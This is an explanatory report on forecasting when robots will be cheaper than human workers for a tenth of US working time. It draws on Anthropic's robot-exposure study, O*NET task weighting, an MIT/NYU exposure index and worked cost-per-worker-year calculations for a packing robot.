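# Forecasting when robots will take up a tenth of work: past improvement, falling costs and a possible break from trend

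## What is being forecast

Forecasts of robot automation estimate how much paid work robots will take over, and by when. A robot here is an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, whatever its shape. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026), robots are now cost-competitive for 0.3 per cent of US job tasks, meaning that they cost no more than a human worker for those tasks. The study projects that this share will reach 10 per cent in about 40 years if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past.

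Anthropic estimated when robots would be the cheaper choice for 10 per cent of American working time, whether or not anybody has bought them. The 40-year estimate is conditional, and it does not mean that robots will do a tenth of American work in 2066.

### Possible, cheaper, in use

A task passes from people to robots in three stages, and forecasters who have different stages in mind can give figures that differ by a factor of a hundred without disagreeing. In the first stage, a robot can do the task, whatever the cost. The share of work that has reached this stage is the economy's *exposure* to robots. In the second, the task is *cost-competitive*, meaning a robot does the same amount of work as a worker for no more than the worker costs. In the third, *adoption*, workplaces use robots for the task.

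Packing boxes is one of the few tasks past the second threshold. Robots can pick up goods, put them in containers, inspect them, label them and seal the parcels, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, a Swedish account of the Anthropic study. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, puts the share of packing work within robots' reach at 97 per cent. Much depends on the setting, since robots pack well in warehouses adapted for them but have more trouble restocking shop shelves, even though both jobs mainly involve moving goods.

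El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's estimate that a robot packer costs $45,400 a year and a human packer $49,000. On average, the robot is only about 7 per cent cheaper, so people could easily still be cheaper in a warehouse that pays less than the average wage or ships awkwardly shaped goods.

Employers may not adopt a robot as soon as it becomes the cheaper option. A manager may have a year left on a staffing contract, lack the money for the purchase, or suspect that next year's model will be better. Anthropic also names capabilities, preferences and regulations as barriers besides price. Adoption does rise with labour costs, but incrementally. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) compared similar US manufacturers on either side of state borders, where minimum wages differ, and found that a 10 per cent rise in the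 minimum wage increases robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent relative to the mean. Their plant data cover imports of industrial robots between 1992 and 2021, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a packing hall in 2026.

The thresholds can also be crossed out of order. A factory that cannot find welders may buy a robot that costs more than a welder would, because otherwise the welding would not get done. Forecasts based on cost omit such purchases, as well as the managers who never get around to buying the cheaper machine.

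The gap between what is feasible and what pays also exists outside robotics. Neil Thompson's group at MIT measured it for computer vision (software that interprets images) and concluded that automation made economic sense for only about 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks, as The Robot Report recounted. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.3 per cent, because it is a share of the wages for one kind of task, while Anthropic's is a share of all US work. Checking an image also doesn't require a robot arm.

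### How to count work

Anthropic counted tasks rather than jobs, because machines rarely take over whole jobs at once. In an earlier study of AI software, it gave the example of a teacher, whose job is only partly exposed because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. In physical work, a robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. 최 reports that automating all of this would cost about five times as much as the welder does.

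The list of tasks comes from O*NET, the US government's public database of occupations, which describes what workers in each one do. Anthropic's robot study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Other automation researchers use the same database for different purposes. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O*NET tasks for their exposure to AI and found that management and science occupations were the most exposed and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. The index in *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) covers 774 occupations and uses the other main part of O*NET, the abilities that each occupation requires. If O*NET describes an occupation badly, several studies that appear independent will share the error.

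Some tasks take up most of a worker's day and others a few minutes a month, so a plain count of tasks would be a poor measure of work. Anthropic describes how it handled this in an earlier study of language models, in a passage that appears in Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*. It first averaged the task scores within each occupation, weighting each task by the fraction of time it takes. It then averaged across occupations, weighting each in proportion to the number of people in it. The robot study also accounts for both time and employment.

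In an invented economy of 100 full-time workers, for example, ten are packers who spend 60 per cent of their hours filling boxes, and the other 90 are office workers who never do. Filling boxes then takes up 6 per cent of all working time (10 workers out of 100, times 0.6). If the database lists 15 tasks for packers and 25 for office workers, filling boxes is one task in 40, so a plain count would give it 2.5 per cent. That number would change whenever an editor split one office task into two. The weighted figure, 6 per cent, is the *task share*, the part of all working time that a set of tasks takes up. Anthropic's "0.3 per cent of job tasks" is a task share, and Dagens PS accordingly reports it as a share of total working time.

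Weighting the tasks doesn't correct for tasks missing from the list. A Stanford-led project called TaskNet interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their accounts into 202 task statements, of which 79 had no counterpart in O*NET, according to Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. When the researchers checked both lists against reports from other workers, TaskNet covered 89 per cent of the reported tasks and O*NET 79 per cent. When they substituted their own lists for O*NET's, some estimates of AI exposure rose and others fell. Six occupations are too few to correct the whole database. As far as the published work shows, nobody has run the same check on robot exposure, so it's unclear whether the missing tasks would raise or lower the 0.3 per cent.

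### What the 10 per cent mark means

Headlines in this field tend to put percentages with different denominators side by side. For example, robots can do 74 per cent of physical work and are cheaper than people for 0.3 per cent of all work. Physical tasks take up about 46 per cent of US working time, and cognitive and interpersonal tasks take up the other 54 per cent. The table converts these shares to hours out of 1,000 average hours of American work. The hours are calculated from Anthropic's percentages, and the last column is calculated by division.

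| | Hours out of 1,000 | Share of physical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 460 | 100% |
| Physical tasks that robots can do today in some setting | 340 | 74% |
| Tasks for which robots are cost-competitive today | 3 | 0.7% |
| The 10 per cent mark | 100 | 22% |

"A tenth of work" means over a fifth of physical work, and reaching it would take a 33-fold rise from the current level. In principle, lower costs alone could be enough, because robots could get there without learning any new tasks if they became cost-competitive for about three-tenths of the hours of work they can already do. But for about half of physical work, robots need a setting built around them, such as an assembly line, and building these settings also costs money.

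The forecast is of when robots will do 10 per cent of work, measured in working time rather than jobs. Robots could reach that share by replacing one job in ten completely or by taking over half the working hours in one job in five, and the two would look very different in the employment statistics. Ten per cent is a round number with no special significance, large enough that everyone would notice and small enough to be within present technical ability.

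The count excludes work that robots already do. Industrial arms have welded car bodies for decades, so no worker now spends time on those welds, and the 10 per cent is a further tenth, taken from what people still do. The count also excludes unpaid housework, which matters when comparing forecasts. In Minval Politika's *The Economist*, a Russian-language retelling of an article in that weekly, experts expect the first million humanoid robots in American kitchens and laundry rooms within 5 to 15 years. Even if they are right, the share of paid work done by robots would hardly change. Finally, the count excludes tasks that don't exist yet. O*NET's lists describe jobs roughly as they are now, but a forecast that runs to the 2060s applies them to an economy in which many people will be doing something else.

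### Which machines count as robots

Definitions of a robot differ on borderline cases. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or the world and have physical effects on that world. This includes surgical instruments that a surgeon steers from a console. Anthropic's definition requires autonomy, which seems to exclude them. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, which early robotic vacuum cleaners, for example, did not use.

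The oldest large group is fixed-program industrial arms, stationary machines that repeat one operation, such as a weld or a lift, exactly as an engineer programmed it. They did much to automate factories, where they still work in 2026. They sense little beyond the position of their own joints. They meet Stanford's definition of a robot, but it is doubtful that they meet Anthropic's, so this report always uses their full name.

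Mobile warehouse robots drive themselves around logistics centres carrying goods, while arms with cameras pick and pack them. These buildings suit mobile robots because the floor is flat, the routes are known and the owner can rearrange the shelves. Self-driving vehicles are also robots, although few people would call them that, and they cope with much less orderly surroundings. In 2026 they carry people and goods on public roads, and self-driving tractors work in fields, which is why taxi drivers and operators of farm machinery head Anthropic's list of the most exposed occupations with at least 20,000 workers.

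General-purpose robots are the newest group and the source of most of the excitement. They are meant to do many tasks with one body and one learned control system, while older machines need a new program or design for each task. Humanoids are the best known, but others have wheels and a pair of arms. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review, some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and for inspection in orderly industrial settings, and are getting close to the dexterity they would need to work near trained staff. The chart behind this judgement is adapted from one by Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, so it may be optimistic. Humanoids are still some way from dealing with the general public. The review adds that other kinds of robots are often better at material handling or repetitive assembly, and that copying the full range of human movement adds cost without guaranteeing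 better work.

The differences between kinds of robot matter to a forecaster because each kind has its own price history and its own tasks. In the same year, a packing robot in an adapted warehouse can cost less than a person while a humanoid that could do the same packing still costs far more.

### Extrapolations and scenarios

*Trend extrapolation* means measuring how fast something changed in the past and assuming it will keep changing at that rate to estimate when it will reach a given level. Anthropic's 40-year figure assumes that equipment costs will keep falling by about 3 per cent a year, as they have in the past. The method needs no theory of why prices fell, and it is a useful check on people who feel sure that this time is different. But it can miss a cause that has only just begun to act, because such a cause leaves little trace in decades of past data. The result also depends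 on which prices the forecaster uses and how far back the data go, and a small change in the yearly rate makes a large difference over several decades.

A *scenario* starts from a supposition about the future and describes what would follow. Anthropic has published scenarios too, on the different question of how AI might change the US economy by 2030. Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* describes three. In the middle one, AI becomes able to do about half of the activities in knowledge work and the economy grows by 5.4 per cent a year. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15.4 per cent. Anthropic stated that these are not predictions and gave them no probabilities, so quoting the extreme case as "Anthropic expects 15 per cent growth" is a misreading.

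The 40-year figure is in a similar position, though its date makes it look more like a prediction. It assumes that the past rate of decline continues. Using it as a forecast requires evidence that the rate probably will continue. People who think it won't expect a *trend break*, a lasting change in the rate of improvement or of price decline. A break might come from AI control systems that let one machine do work that now takes several, or from factories that make robots by the million. Either scenario can be used to calculate a date much earlier than the 2060s, but how much weight that date deserves depends on the evidence that the break has begun or soon will.

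## What robots can do today, and how fast that has grown

Robots can do the physical tasks that fill 34 per cent of American working time, but most of them only in limited settings, according to an Anthropic study by Legate-Yang and Massenkoff. The researchers calculated it from ratings of individual tasks. Any forecast of when robots will do 10 per cent of work depends on this figure, because a robot must be able to do a task before it can do it more cheaply.

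### Four grades of ability

Each physical task has one of four grades, based on how controlled the surroundings must be for a robot to do it. E0 means that no current robot can do the task anywhere. E1 means that a robot can do it, but only in a workplace built for robots, such as an assembly line. E2 means that a robot can do it in an orderly workplace that people also use, and 최 gives the warehouse as an example. E3 means that a robot can do it in an unstructured setting, such as a public road.

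The table shows how American physical work divides among the grades. The hours are rounded and come from the same 1,000 average hours of work as before, 460 of which are physical.

| Grade | Where a robot can do the task | Share of physical work | Hours out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E0 | Nowhere | 26% | 120 |
| E1 | Workplaces built for robots | 50% | 230 |
| E2 | Orderly workplaces that people use | 22% | 100 |
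| E3 | Unstructured settings | 2% | 10 |

The last three rows add up to 34 per cent, and E1 makes up two-thirds of that. Before using a robot for an E1 task, an employer has to change the workplace, for example by adding a conveyor that delivers every part at the same angle. In the kinds of places where people do the work now, robots can do 110 of every 1,000 hours, barely more than a tenth.

Anthropic also gives each occupation a score from 0 to 3. According to Dagens PS, the score reflects both how much of the job robots can do and how much the workplace would have to be adapted, so a robot that needs extensive changes to the workplace counts for less than one that can work there as it is. A time-weighted average of the task grades would fit this description. If the score is calculated that way, a driver who spends 70 per cent of the day on E3 driving, 10 per cent on an E1 task and the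 rest on things that robots can't do would score 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2. Taxi drivers also score 2.2, the highest on the list of larger occupations that El Español reproduces.

Jobs with the same score can differ in how much of the work robots could do and what employers would have to change first. A job made up entirely of E1 tasks scores 1, and so does a job in which robots can do a third of the work on any street and none of the rest. To automate the first job, the employer would have to rebuild the workplace. In the second, a robot could take over a third of the work straight away, but people would still have to do the rest however much the employer spent.

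The score leaves out cost, so the ranking is a poor guide to the order in which robots will become the cheaper choice. Robots are already cheap enough to compete with packers, yet packers are not among the ten most exposed occupations. Packing happens in orderly buildings, and if the 97 per cent of it that robots can do were all graded E2, its score would be 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, which is below that of a taxi driver.

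### Which jobs score high and low

Besides taxi drivers and operators of farm machinery, the top ten includes drivers of light trucks, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, forklift operators, operators of road pavers and rollers, refuse collectors, drivers who also sell what they deliver, recycling workers, and machine operators in surface mines. All but the refuse collectors and recycling workers mainly operate a vehicle or a mobile machine. Driving suits robots because it involves almost no handling of objects. A self-driving taxi has to see and steer well, but it has nothing to pick up unless a passenger brings luggage.

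Nurses and general repair workers are near the other end. Present-day robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled surroundings. Nursing takes nimble fingers, physical contact and an understanding of the patient. Mechanics also need nimble fingers, and they have to cope with unpredictable situations. The tasks are rated E0 rather than E1 because a better-designed hospital or garage wouldn't remove these difficulties. El Español attributes the 26 per cent of physical work that robots can't do to robots' weak fine motor skills and poor balance when conditions change.

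Language models alone could affect about 50 per cent of the tasks in the economy, robots alone 34 per cent, and the two together 81 per cent, so only about 3 per cent of tasks are exposed to both. In transport and logistics, adding robots raises exposure from under 15 per cent to about 90 per cent. Neither technology could affect the remaining 19 per cent of tasks in the economy. At most 12 points of that can be physical work, and the rest must be mainly work with other people, such as much of what social workers do.

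Workers in jobs that are highly exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour on average, while workers in unexposed jobs earn $52.97. Robots are best at the work that is cheapest to hire people for. If they were as good at surgery as they are at driving forklifts, far more of their abilities would already be profitable to use.

### Demonstrations and routine use

Anthropic rated the tasks against robots that have already been demonstrated, not machines that exist only in a company's plans, according to *How exposed is work to robotics?*, a working paper by Sartor, Seamans and Thompson of MIT and New York University. But a task that a robot has done a few times on camera can get the same rating as one that robots have done in warehouses for years.

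For some work, such as driving, the grade is based on robots already in routine use. Sorting robots separate recyclable materials, and automated systems empty refuse bins. InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026) reports that Anthropic's definition of a robot also includes warehouse arms and automated car washes, which drivers pay to use every day.

Other grades cover jobs that robots do only in part. Robot cleaners are in use, but they are often slower than people and limited to certain parts of the job. Welding robots are thoroughly proven, but a person or another machine must do the work around the weld. In both cases, a forecaster could easily mistake strong evidence that robots can do the central task for evidence that they can do the whole job.

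Humanoids have the weakest record of useful work. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson write that humanoids have existed for decades, mostly in research and more recently in entertainment, but have yet to show that they can contribute to meaningful work with objects. The Stanford review, however, judged some of them ready for simple assembly. Almost all the evidence of routine use comes from machines designed for one kind of job.

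Whether a robot that works in a demonstration is ready for routine use depends largely on how often it fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot handles 500 parcels an hour and a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. If the robot succeeds 99 times out of 100, it fails five times an hour and needs ten minutes of help, so one worker can look after six robots. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, it fails 50 times an hour and needs 100 minutes of help, so a robot meant to replace one worker would need more than one to assist it. A short film might not reveal the difference, because either robot could handle ten parcels in a row without failing.

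Robots also have to cope when the setting changes, for example from a warehouse to a shop. The E-grades partly capture this difficulty because they record the setting, but they don't record speed or failure rates. A robot might do one E2 task as fast as a person and another at a third of that pace, and an employer would have to buy three robots to match one person on the slower task.

### Ratings from a language model

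Anthropic used its own language model, Claude, to help judge what robots can do. A panel of engineers would need months to grade thousands of tasks, and its members would start to grade by different standards. A model can quickly apply one set of instructions to the whole list, and researchers can run it again when robots improve. But a model's information about robots comes mainly from what people have written about them, and companies write more about successful trials than abandoned ones, which could make the grades too high. The grades could also be too low if a robot appeared after the model's training data ends.

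The working paper from MIT and New York University has the most useful evidence on how far to trust such ratings, because it also used a language model and then checked the results against people. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson asked GPT-OSS-20B to judge how closely robot capabilities relate to human abilities. The model answered five times in each of four roles: robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and safety inspector. The four roles produced nearly identical rankings of occupations. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because the same model played every role. In a more demanding test against a survey of people, the model put things in much the same order as the people did, but its scores were at the wrong level. Lyu and Thompson (2026) had found the same pattern in other work with language models as judges, so Sartor,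 Seamans and Thompson tell readers to treat their results as a ranking.

If Claude's grades have the same weakness, the finding that taxi drivers are more exposed than nurses is fairly reliable, but the figure of 74 per cent of physical work is less so, because it is an absolute level rather than a ranking. The weakness may not carry over fully, though, because a model may well be better at questions of fact. Whether a robot has ever loaded a pallet is a fact that somebody could look up, whereas how closely "grasping" relates to "manual dexterity" is a matter of judgement.

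Anthropic's historical data provide a further, indirect check on the ranking of jobs by exposure. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs with higher exposure. A meaningless ranking would be unlikely to produce that result, although other causes, such as competition from imports, also hit many of the same factory jobs. Again, the check supports the order of the jobs but not the level of their scores, because the pattern would be the same if every score were halved.

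The wording of the tasks is another source of error. TaskNet compared its interview-based lists with O*NET and found 58 statements that refined an existing description, in addition to the missing tasks. Such details can change a grade. A robot may be able to "clean floors" but not to clean under the beds in an occupied ward, and a rater who has only the short description can't tell which of these the worker does all day.

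### Robots as they might become

*How exposed is work to robotics?* also offers its own index, from MIT and NYU. Unlike Anthropic's ratings of what robots can do now, it measures how much each occupation relies on the abilities that robotics research is trying to reproduce. The paper describes the index as an upper bound on what physical automation could affect, because it ignores the performance of current machines, their cost and any safety rules.

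The authors began with 78 academic, industry and standards documents, from which they extracted 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing force. O*NET lists 52 human abilities, from finger dexterity to written comprehension. The language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4, and the authors divided the average rating by four to get a number between 0 and 1. Adding up the 16 numbers for one ability gives its relatedness to robotics, R, which can be anything from 0 to 16. An occupation's exposure is then the average of R over all its abilities, with the more important ones counting for more:

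exposure = Σ(R × w) ÷ Σw, where w = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

O*NET gives the importance of each ability in a job, on a scale up to 5, and the level the job requires, on a scale up to 7. Suppose there were only two abilities, manual dexterity with an R of 8 and written comprehension with an R of 1. A tailor with a weight of 0.4 for dexterity and 0.08 for comprehension would score (8 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.08) ÷ 0.48, or about 6.8. A lecturer with weights of 0.02 and 0.8 would score about 1.2. The authors then rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations. The final scores run from −2.38 to 2.11. They can't be converted into a percentage of work, so the index can't confirm or refute Anthropic's 34 per cent.

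The MIT and NYU index and Anthropic's ranking partly agree on which jobs are most exposed. Forklift operators, paving-machine operators and excavator operators in surface mines are in the top 20 of the MIT and NYU index and the top ten of Anthropic's ranking. University teaching jobs make up most of the bottom 20. Lower-paid work that requires less education is more exposed on both measures.

The two sources disagree about some jobs. Sewing machine operators rank second out of 774 occupations in the MIT and NYU index but don't appear in Anthropic's list of ten. Sewing depends almost entirely on hands and eyes, which makes it similar to what robotics researchers work on, but cloth is hard for a robot to handle because it is limp and shifts under the needle. Installation and repair jobs score 0.92 standard deviations above the average occupation in the index, the fifth highest of 22 job families,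 whereas Anthropic found that robots can do little general repair work in any setting. Healthcare practitioners, the family that includes nurses, score close to the average in the index.

Better robots would open up the most new work in jobs that score high on potential and low on present ability, and repair is the clearest example. A forecaster who expects AI to make robots much more capable should expect the E0 share to shrink first in repair. If robots still can't help mechanics in ten years, that would be evidence against this expectation.

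The authors also tested which capabilities matter most by removing them from the index one at a time. Removing the most influential one, physical collaboration with people, moved the average occupation by only 2.5 percentile points in the ranking. Removing all four kinds of manipulation together had 2.5 times the effect of removing them separately, because capabilities of the same kind can substitute for one another in the formula. Removing touch and force sensing had the least effect, a shift of 0.4 points. That is hard to believe of real robots, since a machine that can't feel how hard it is squeezing is of little use to a nurse. The result comes from adding capabilities together when many real tasks need several at once, a limitation the authors acknowledge. The test is better evidence of how stable the ranking is than of which research problem to solve first.

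### Two per cent of the remainder each year

According to Anthropic, robots have each year become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't do. To make this kind of estimate, researchers must judge when robots first became able to do each task. Errors in dating individual tasks partly cancel out when averaged over thousands of tasks, but a general tendency to date breakthroughs too early or too late would not.

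The 2 per cent applies to the remainder and not to all physical work. If robots gained two percentage points of all physical work each year, they would be able to do everything in about 13 years. As it is, the remainder shrinks by a fiftieth annually:

remaining share after t years = today's share × 0.98^t

The remaining share is 26.3 per cent of physical work today and, shrinking by 2 per cent a year, would be 25.8 per cent after one year. After ten years it would be 26.3 × 0.817 = 21.5 per cent, and after forty years 26.3 × 0.446 = 11.7 per cent. At this rate, the remaining share halves in about 34 years. The table also extends the formula back to 1977, when Anthropic's comparison with wages and jobs begins, according to InternetUA. This assumes that the 2 per cent rate applies to roughly the same period.

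| Year | Physical work robots cannot do | Physical work robots can do | Exposure as a share of all working time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 71% | 29% | 13% |
| 2001 | 44% | 56% | 26% |
| 2026 | 26% | 74% | 34% |
| 2036 | 21% | 79% | 36% |
| 2066 | 12% | 88% | 41% |

Extended further back, the formula gives 1960 as the year when robots could do nothing. That looks about right, since General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, lifting hot metal castings. Its estimates for the following years are less convincing. Under the formula, robots take on a fixed share of the work they cannot yet do, so growth is fastest at the start, when the most work remains. It estimates that robots could do 18 per cent of physical work by 1970, when in fact they could do little more than lift, weld and spray.

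The figure of 56 per cent for 2001 is also hard to accept. Even today, robots can do only 50 per cent of physical work in the E1 category, which demands a workplace built for them. To reach 56 per cent in 2001, they would have needed every E1 ability they have now and some E2 or E3 abilities, at a time when no driverless taxis were on the roads. Progress was probably slower than 2 per cent a year for the first decades and has been faster since. If robots could do 40 per cent of physical work in 2001, for example, the remainder has shrunk by about 3.2 per cent a year since then. The long-run average may therefore understate the current pace.

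If robots could do nothing at all in 1977, they would have had to gain 2.7 per cent of the remaining work each year to reach 74 per cent in 49 years. The average rate can't have been higher than that if the present level is right. If the average was 2 per cent, robots would be able to do at least 63 per cent of physical work now. Anyone who thinks the true figure today is 50 per cent must therefore also reject the 2 per cent average, because the rate could then be no higher than 1.4 per cent.

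None of this changes the long-range results much, because robots can already do most physical work. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, they would be able to do 86 per cent of it in 2066, and at 2.5 per cent they would be able to do 90 per cent. Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of all working time, and those that robots can already do take up 34 per cent, so even if robots could do every physical task, exposure would rise by only about a third.

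### Whether ability or cost holds robots back

Robots can already do 340 of every 1,000 hours of work, more than three times what the 10 per cent mark requires, so falling costs alone could take them past it. If instead they learned every remaining physical task tomorrow, at today's prices for the tasks they can already do, the share of work where they are cost-competitive would hardly change. On Anthropic's figures, cost is a tighter limit than capability.

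The conclusion holds even if the ratings contain large errors. Ability would be the obstacle only if robots could do less than 10 per cent of all work. For that to be true, more than 70 per cent of the work Anthropic rated as within robots' reach would have to be beyond them. A language model's scores could easily be off by a fifth or a third overall, but an error of 70 per cent would contradict what anybody can see in a modern warehouse or car factory.

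The margin is much smaller if employers won't rebuild their workplaces. Without the E1 tasks, robots can do 11 per cent of work, and they would have to become the cheaper choice for nine-tenths of that to take up a tenth of all work. A restaurant with a small kitchen, or a builder who works on a different site every month, can't install an assembly line at any reasonable price. Such employers need robots that can work in ordinary, untidy places, and Anthropic's grades show that robots mostly lack this ability.

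Ability and cost are therefore less separate than they look in two columns of percentages. A robot that learns to do an E1 task in an ordinary workplace, or to do it twice as fast, saves its owner money without adding to the 340 hours. The 2 per cent rate leaves out this progress because it counts only work that robots previously could not do at all. Over the next decade, robots could improve a great deal in the ways that matter most to employers while measured exposure rises only from 34 to 36 per cent.

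## When a robot costs less than a worker

To tell whether a robot is cheaper than a worker, an employer needs to compare the robot's yearly cost with what people would cost to do the work it does in that year. The robot's advertised price is only one of the numbers needed.

### The cost formula

The yearly cost of a robot has five parts:

yearly cost = (purchase price + integration cost) ÷ service life + maintenance + energy + computing + human supervision

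*Integration cost* is the cost of the engineering, programming, fixtures that hold parts in place, safety systems and building changes needed to make a purchased robot work on a particular site. Service life is the number of years before the employer replaces the installation. Computing is the hardware or online service that runs the control software. In McKinsey's *The age of thinking machines*, Zina Cole, a partner at the consultancy, describes it as an expensive part that could be on the robot, elsewhere in the building or in the cloud. Supervision includes the time people spend clearing jams and restarting the robot.

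The robot's output can be measured in worker-years, where one worker-year is what a full-time employee gets done in a year:

output = speed × success rate × (robot's useful hours ÷ worker's hours)

A robot's speed is measured relative to a person's, and its success rate is the share of attempts that nobody has to redo. Its *utilisation* is its useful hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. A robot is cost-competitive if its yearly cost divided by its output is no more than a worker's wages plus benefits. Halving a robot's speed therefore doubles its cost per unit of work, whatever its purchase price.

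### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse is considering a robot for one packing station. The robot's figures below are invented, but the worker's yearly cost is Anthropic's figure for a packer.

| Item | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase price | $40,000 |
| Integration cost | $120,000 |
| Service life | 8 years |
| Computing | $3,000 a year |
| Maintenance | $2.00 per hour of use |
| Energy | $0.50 per hour of use |
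| Supervision, with one worker for seven robots | $3.50 per hour of use |
| Speed | 80% of a person's |
| Success rate | 95% |
| Worker | $49,000 for 2,000 hours, or $24.50 an hour |

A robot costs $160,000 upfront, or $20,000 for each year of service. Computing adds $3,000 a year, for a fixed cost of $23,000 however much the robot works. If it works one shift, 2,000 hours a year, the costs that depend on use add $12,000, for a total of $35,000. The robot does only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 of a worker's output, so a full worker-year from robots costs $35,000 ÷ 0.76, or about $46,100. That is 6 per cent less than the $49,000 a worker costs.

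The next table shows what the same robot costs for each hour of human work it replaces, at different speeds and hours of use. The robot costs less than the worker wherever the figure is below $24.50.

| Useful hours a year | Utilisation | At half a person's speed | At 80% | At a person's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (half a shift) | 11% | $61.05 | $38.16 | $30.53 |
| 2,000 (one shift) | 23% | $36.84 | $23.03 | $18.42 |
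| 4,000 (two shifts) | 46% | $24.74 | $15.46 | $12.37 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | 68% | $20.70 | $12.94 | $10.35 |

At 80 per cent of human speed, the robot breaks even with a worker at about 1,820 hours a year, or seven hours a day, five days a week. In a warehouse that packs on two shifts, it costs 37 per cent less than a worker. If the warehouse is busy only in the mornings, it costs over 50 per cent more. A robot at half human speed needs a third shift to break even, and many workplaces have no work for it at night. Restaurants, building sites and shops are much less able than a large warehouse to spread fixed costs over long hours.

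For general-purpose robots, the machine itself can limit the hours worked. Christian Jansen, another McKinsey partner, says they now have an uptime of around two hours and will need eight to twelve, a typical shift, for productive use. If the robot in the example had to charge for an hour after every two hours of work, it would do about 1,330 useful hours a year on a single shift, and having it do an hour's worth of human work would cost about $31.

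Supervision sets a minimum hourly cost, because the total spent on it grows with every hour the robot runs. If one worker could look after only two robots instead of seven, supervision would cost $12.25 an hour. The robot would then cost about $27 an hour on two shifts, still more than the worker, and would only just break even on three. Failure rates therefore matter a lot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues explain in *Physical AI* (2026) that when a robot fails, it may damage an object or end up in a position from which it can't continue its original plan. They add that fewer interventions can reduce cost, but that withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

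The formula also explains why people quote such different hourly costs for robots. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) takes its title from this spread. The invented packing robot's hourly cost can be close to either figure. Its purchase price and electricity, spread over two shifts, come to $1.75 an hour. Its full cost on one shift, at half a person's speed, is about $37 for each hour of human work replaced. Anyone who quotes an hourly cost should say which costs it includes and whether the hour is one of running time or of human work replaced.

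### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic made the same kind of comparison for real jobs. According to Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, the company's researchers estimated costs including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, then calculated what robots would cost in a year to do the same amount of work as a person. Comparing one robot with one worker would have made slow robots look too cheap.

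None of these costs was measured in a workplace. The researchers used Claude to help estimate them from various materials, as they did for the ratings of ability. Cost data are often limited. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assesses robots on individual tasks by success rate, speed relative to a person, cost and how well the skill carries over to new surroundings. It notes that data on one or more of these are limited in some cases. An error in speed directly affects the estimated cost per unit of work. If Claude judged a robot to be as fast as a person but it is really a fifth slower, each unit of work costs 25 per cent more than estimated.

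Anthropic found robots cost-competitive for 0.3 per cent of working time. The government's pay survey covers about 153 million workers, by the counts in Rational Ground's *How Cooked Is Your Job Because of AI?*, so that share is roughly the work of 460,000 people. Packing is the clearest case, with robots costing $45,400 a year and a worker $49,000.

In most jobs, robots are not close to costing less than workers. According to El Español, a robot costs 3.8 times as much as a person for dishwashing, about five times as much for welding and almost six times as much for cleaning. To compete with people, the yearly cost of robots would have to fall by 74 per cent for dishwashing, 80 per cent for welding and over 80 per cent for cleaning.

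Cleaning robots are expensive because they are slow and do only part of the job. Welding robots are expensive because they need other equipment for the work around the weld. A cheaper welding arm would therefore do little to close the cost gap with human workers, but a faster cleaning robot would directly lower the cost of cleaning.

Anthropic also estimated that if robots became 20 per cent cheaper, the cost-competitive share of American working time would rise from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, according to 최. That would still be less than a twelfth of the 10 per cent mark. The estimate implies that robots now cost up to 25 per cent more than people for about half a per cent of working time.

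### Whether $49,000 is pay or full labour cost

The comparison for packers is so close that it depends on whether the $49,000 includes only wages or also the payroll taxes, health insurance, paid leave and other benefits that an employer pays for. El Español uses both "compensation", which would include these, and "salary", which would not.

Pay data suggest that the $49,000 figure for packers is the full labour cost. Rational Ground quotes the US Labor Department's median yearly pay for May 2025, which was $34,810 for dishwashers, $35,510 for housekeepers and $50,980 for all jobs. If $49,000 were pay alone, packers would earn almost as much as the typical American worker, which is unlikely for one of the least skilled jobs in a warehouse. If they earn about $35,000, like dishwashers and housekeepers, the remaining $14,000 would be benefits and taxes, or 29 per cent of the total, which is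 close to the usual share for American employers.

This evidence is indirect, and a mistake would matter. If $49,000 were pay alone, the full cost of a packer would be nearly $69,000, robots would be about a third cheaper, and warehouses would already have a strong reason to switch. If $49,000 is the full cost, a dishwasher would also cost an employer about that much, and robots that did the same work would cost about $185,000 a year.

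### Why a 7 per cent saving changes little

Robots save $3,600 a year on each packer, or about 7 per cent. A manager deciding whether to buy them has to weigh that saving against the money tied up in the purchase and the chance that the estimate is wrong.

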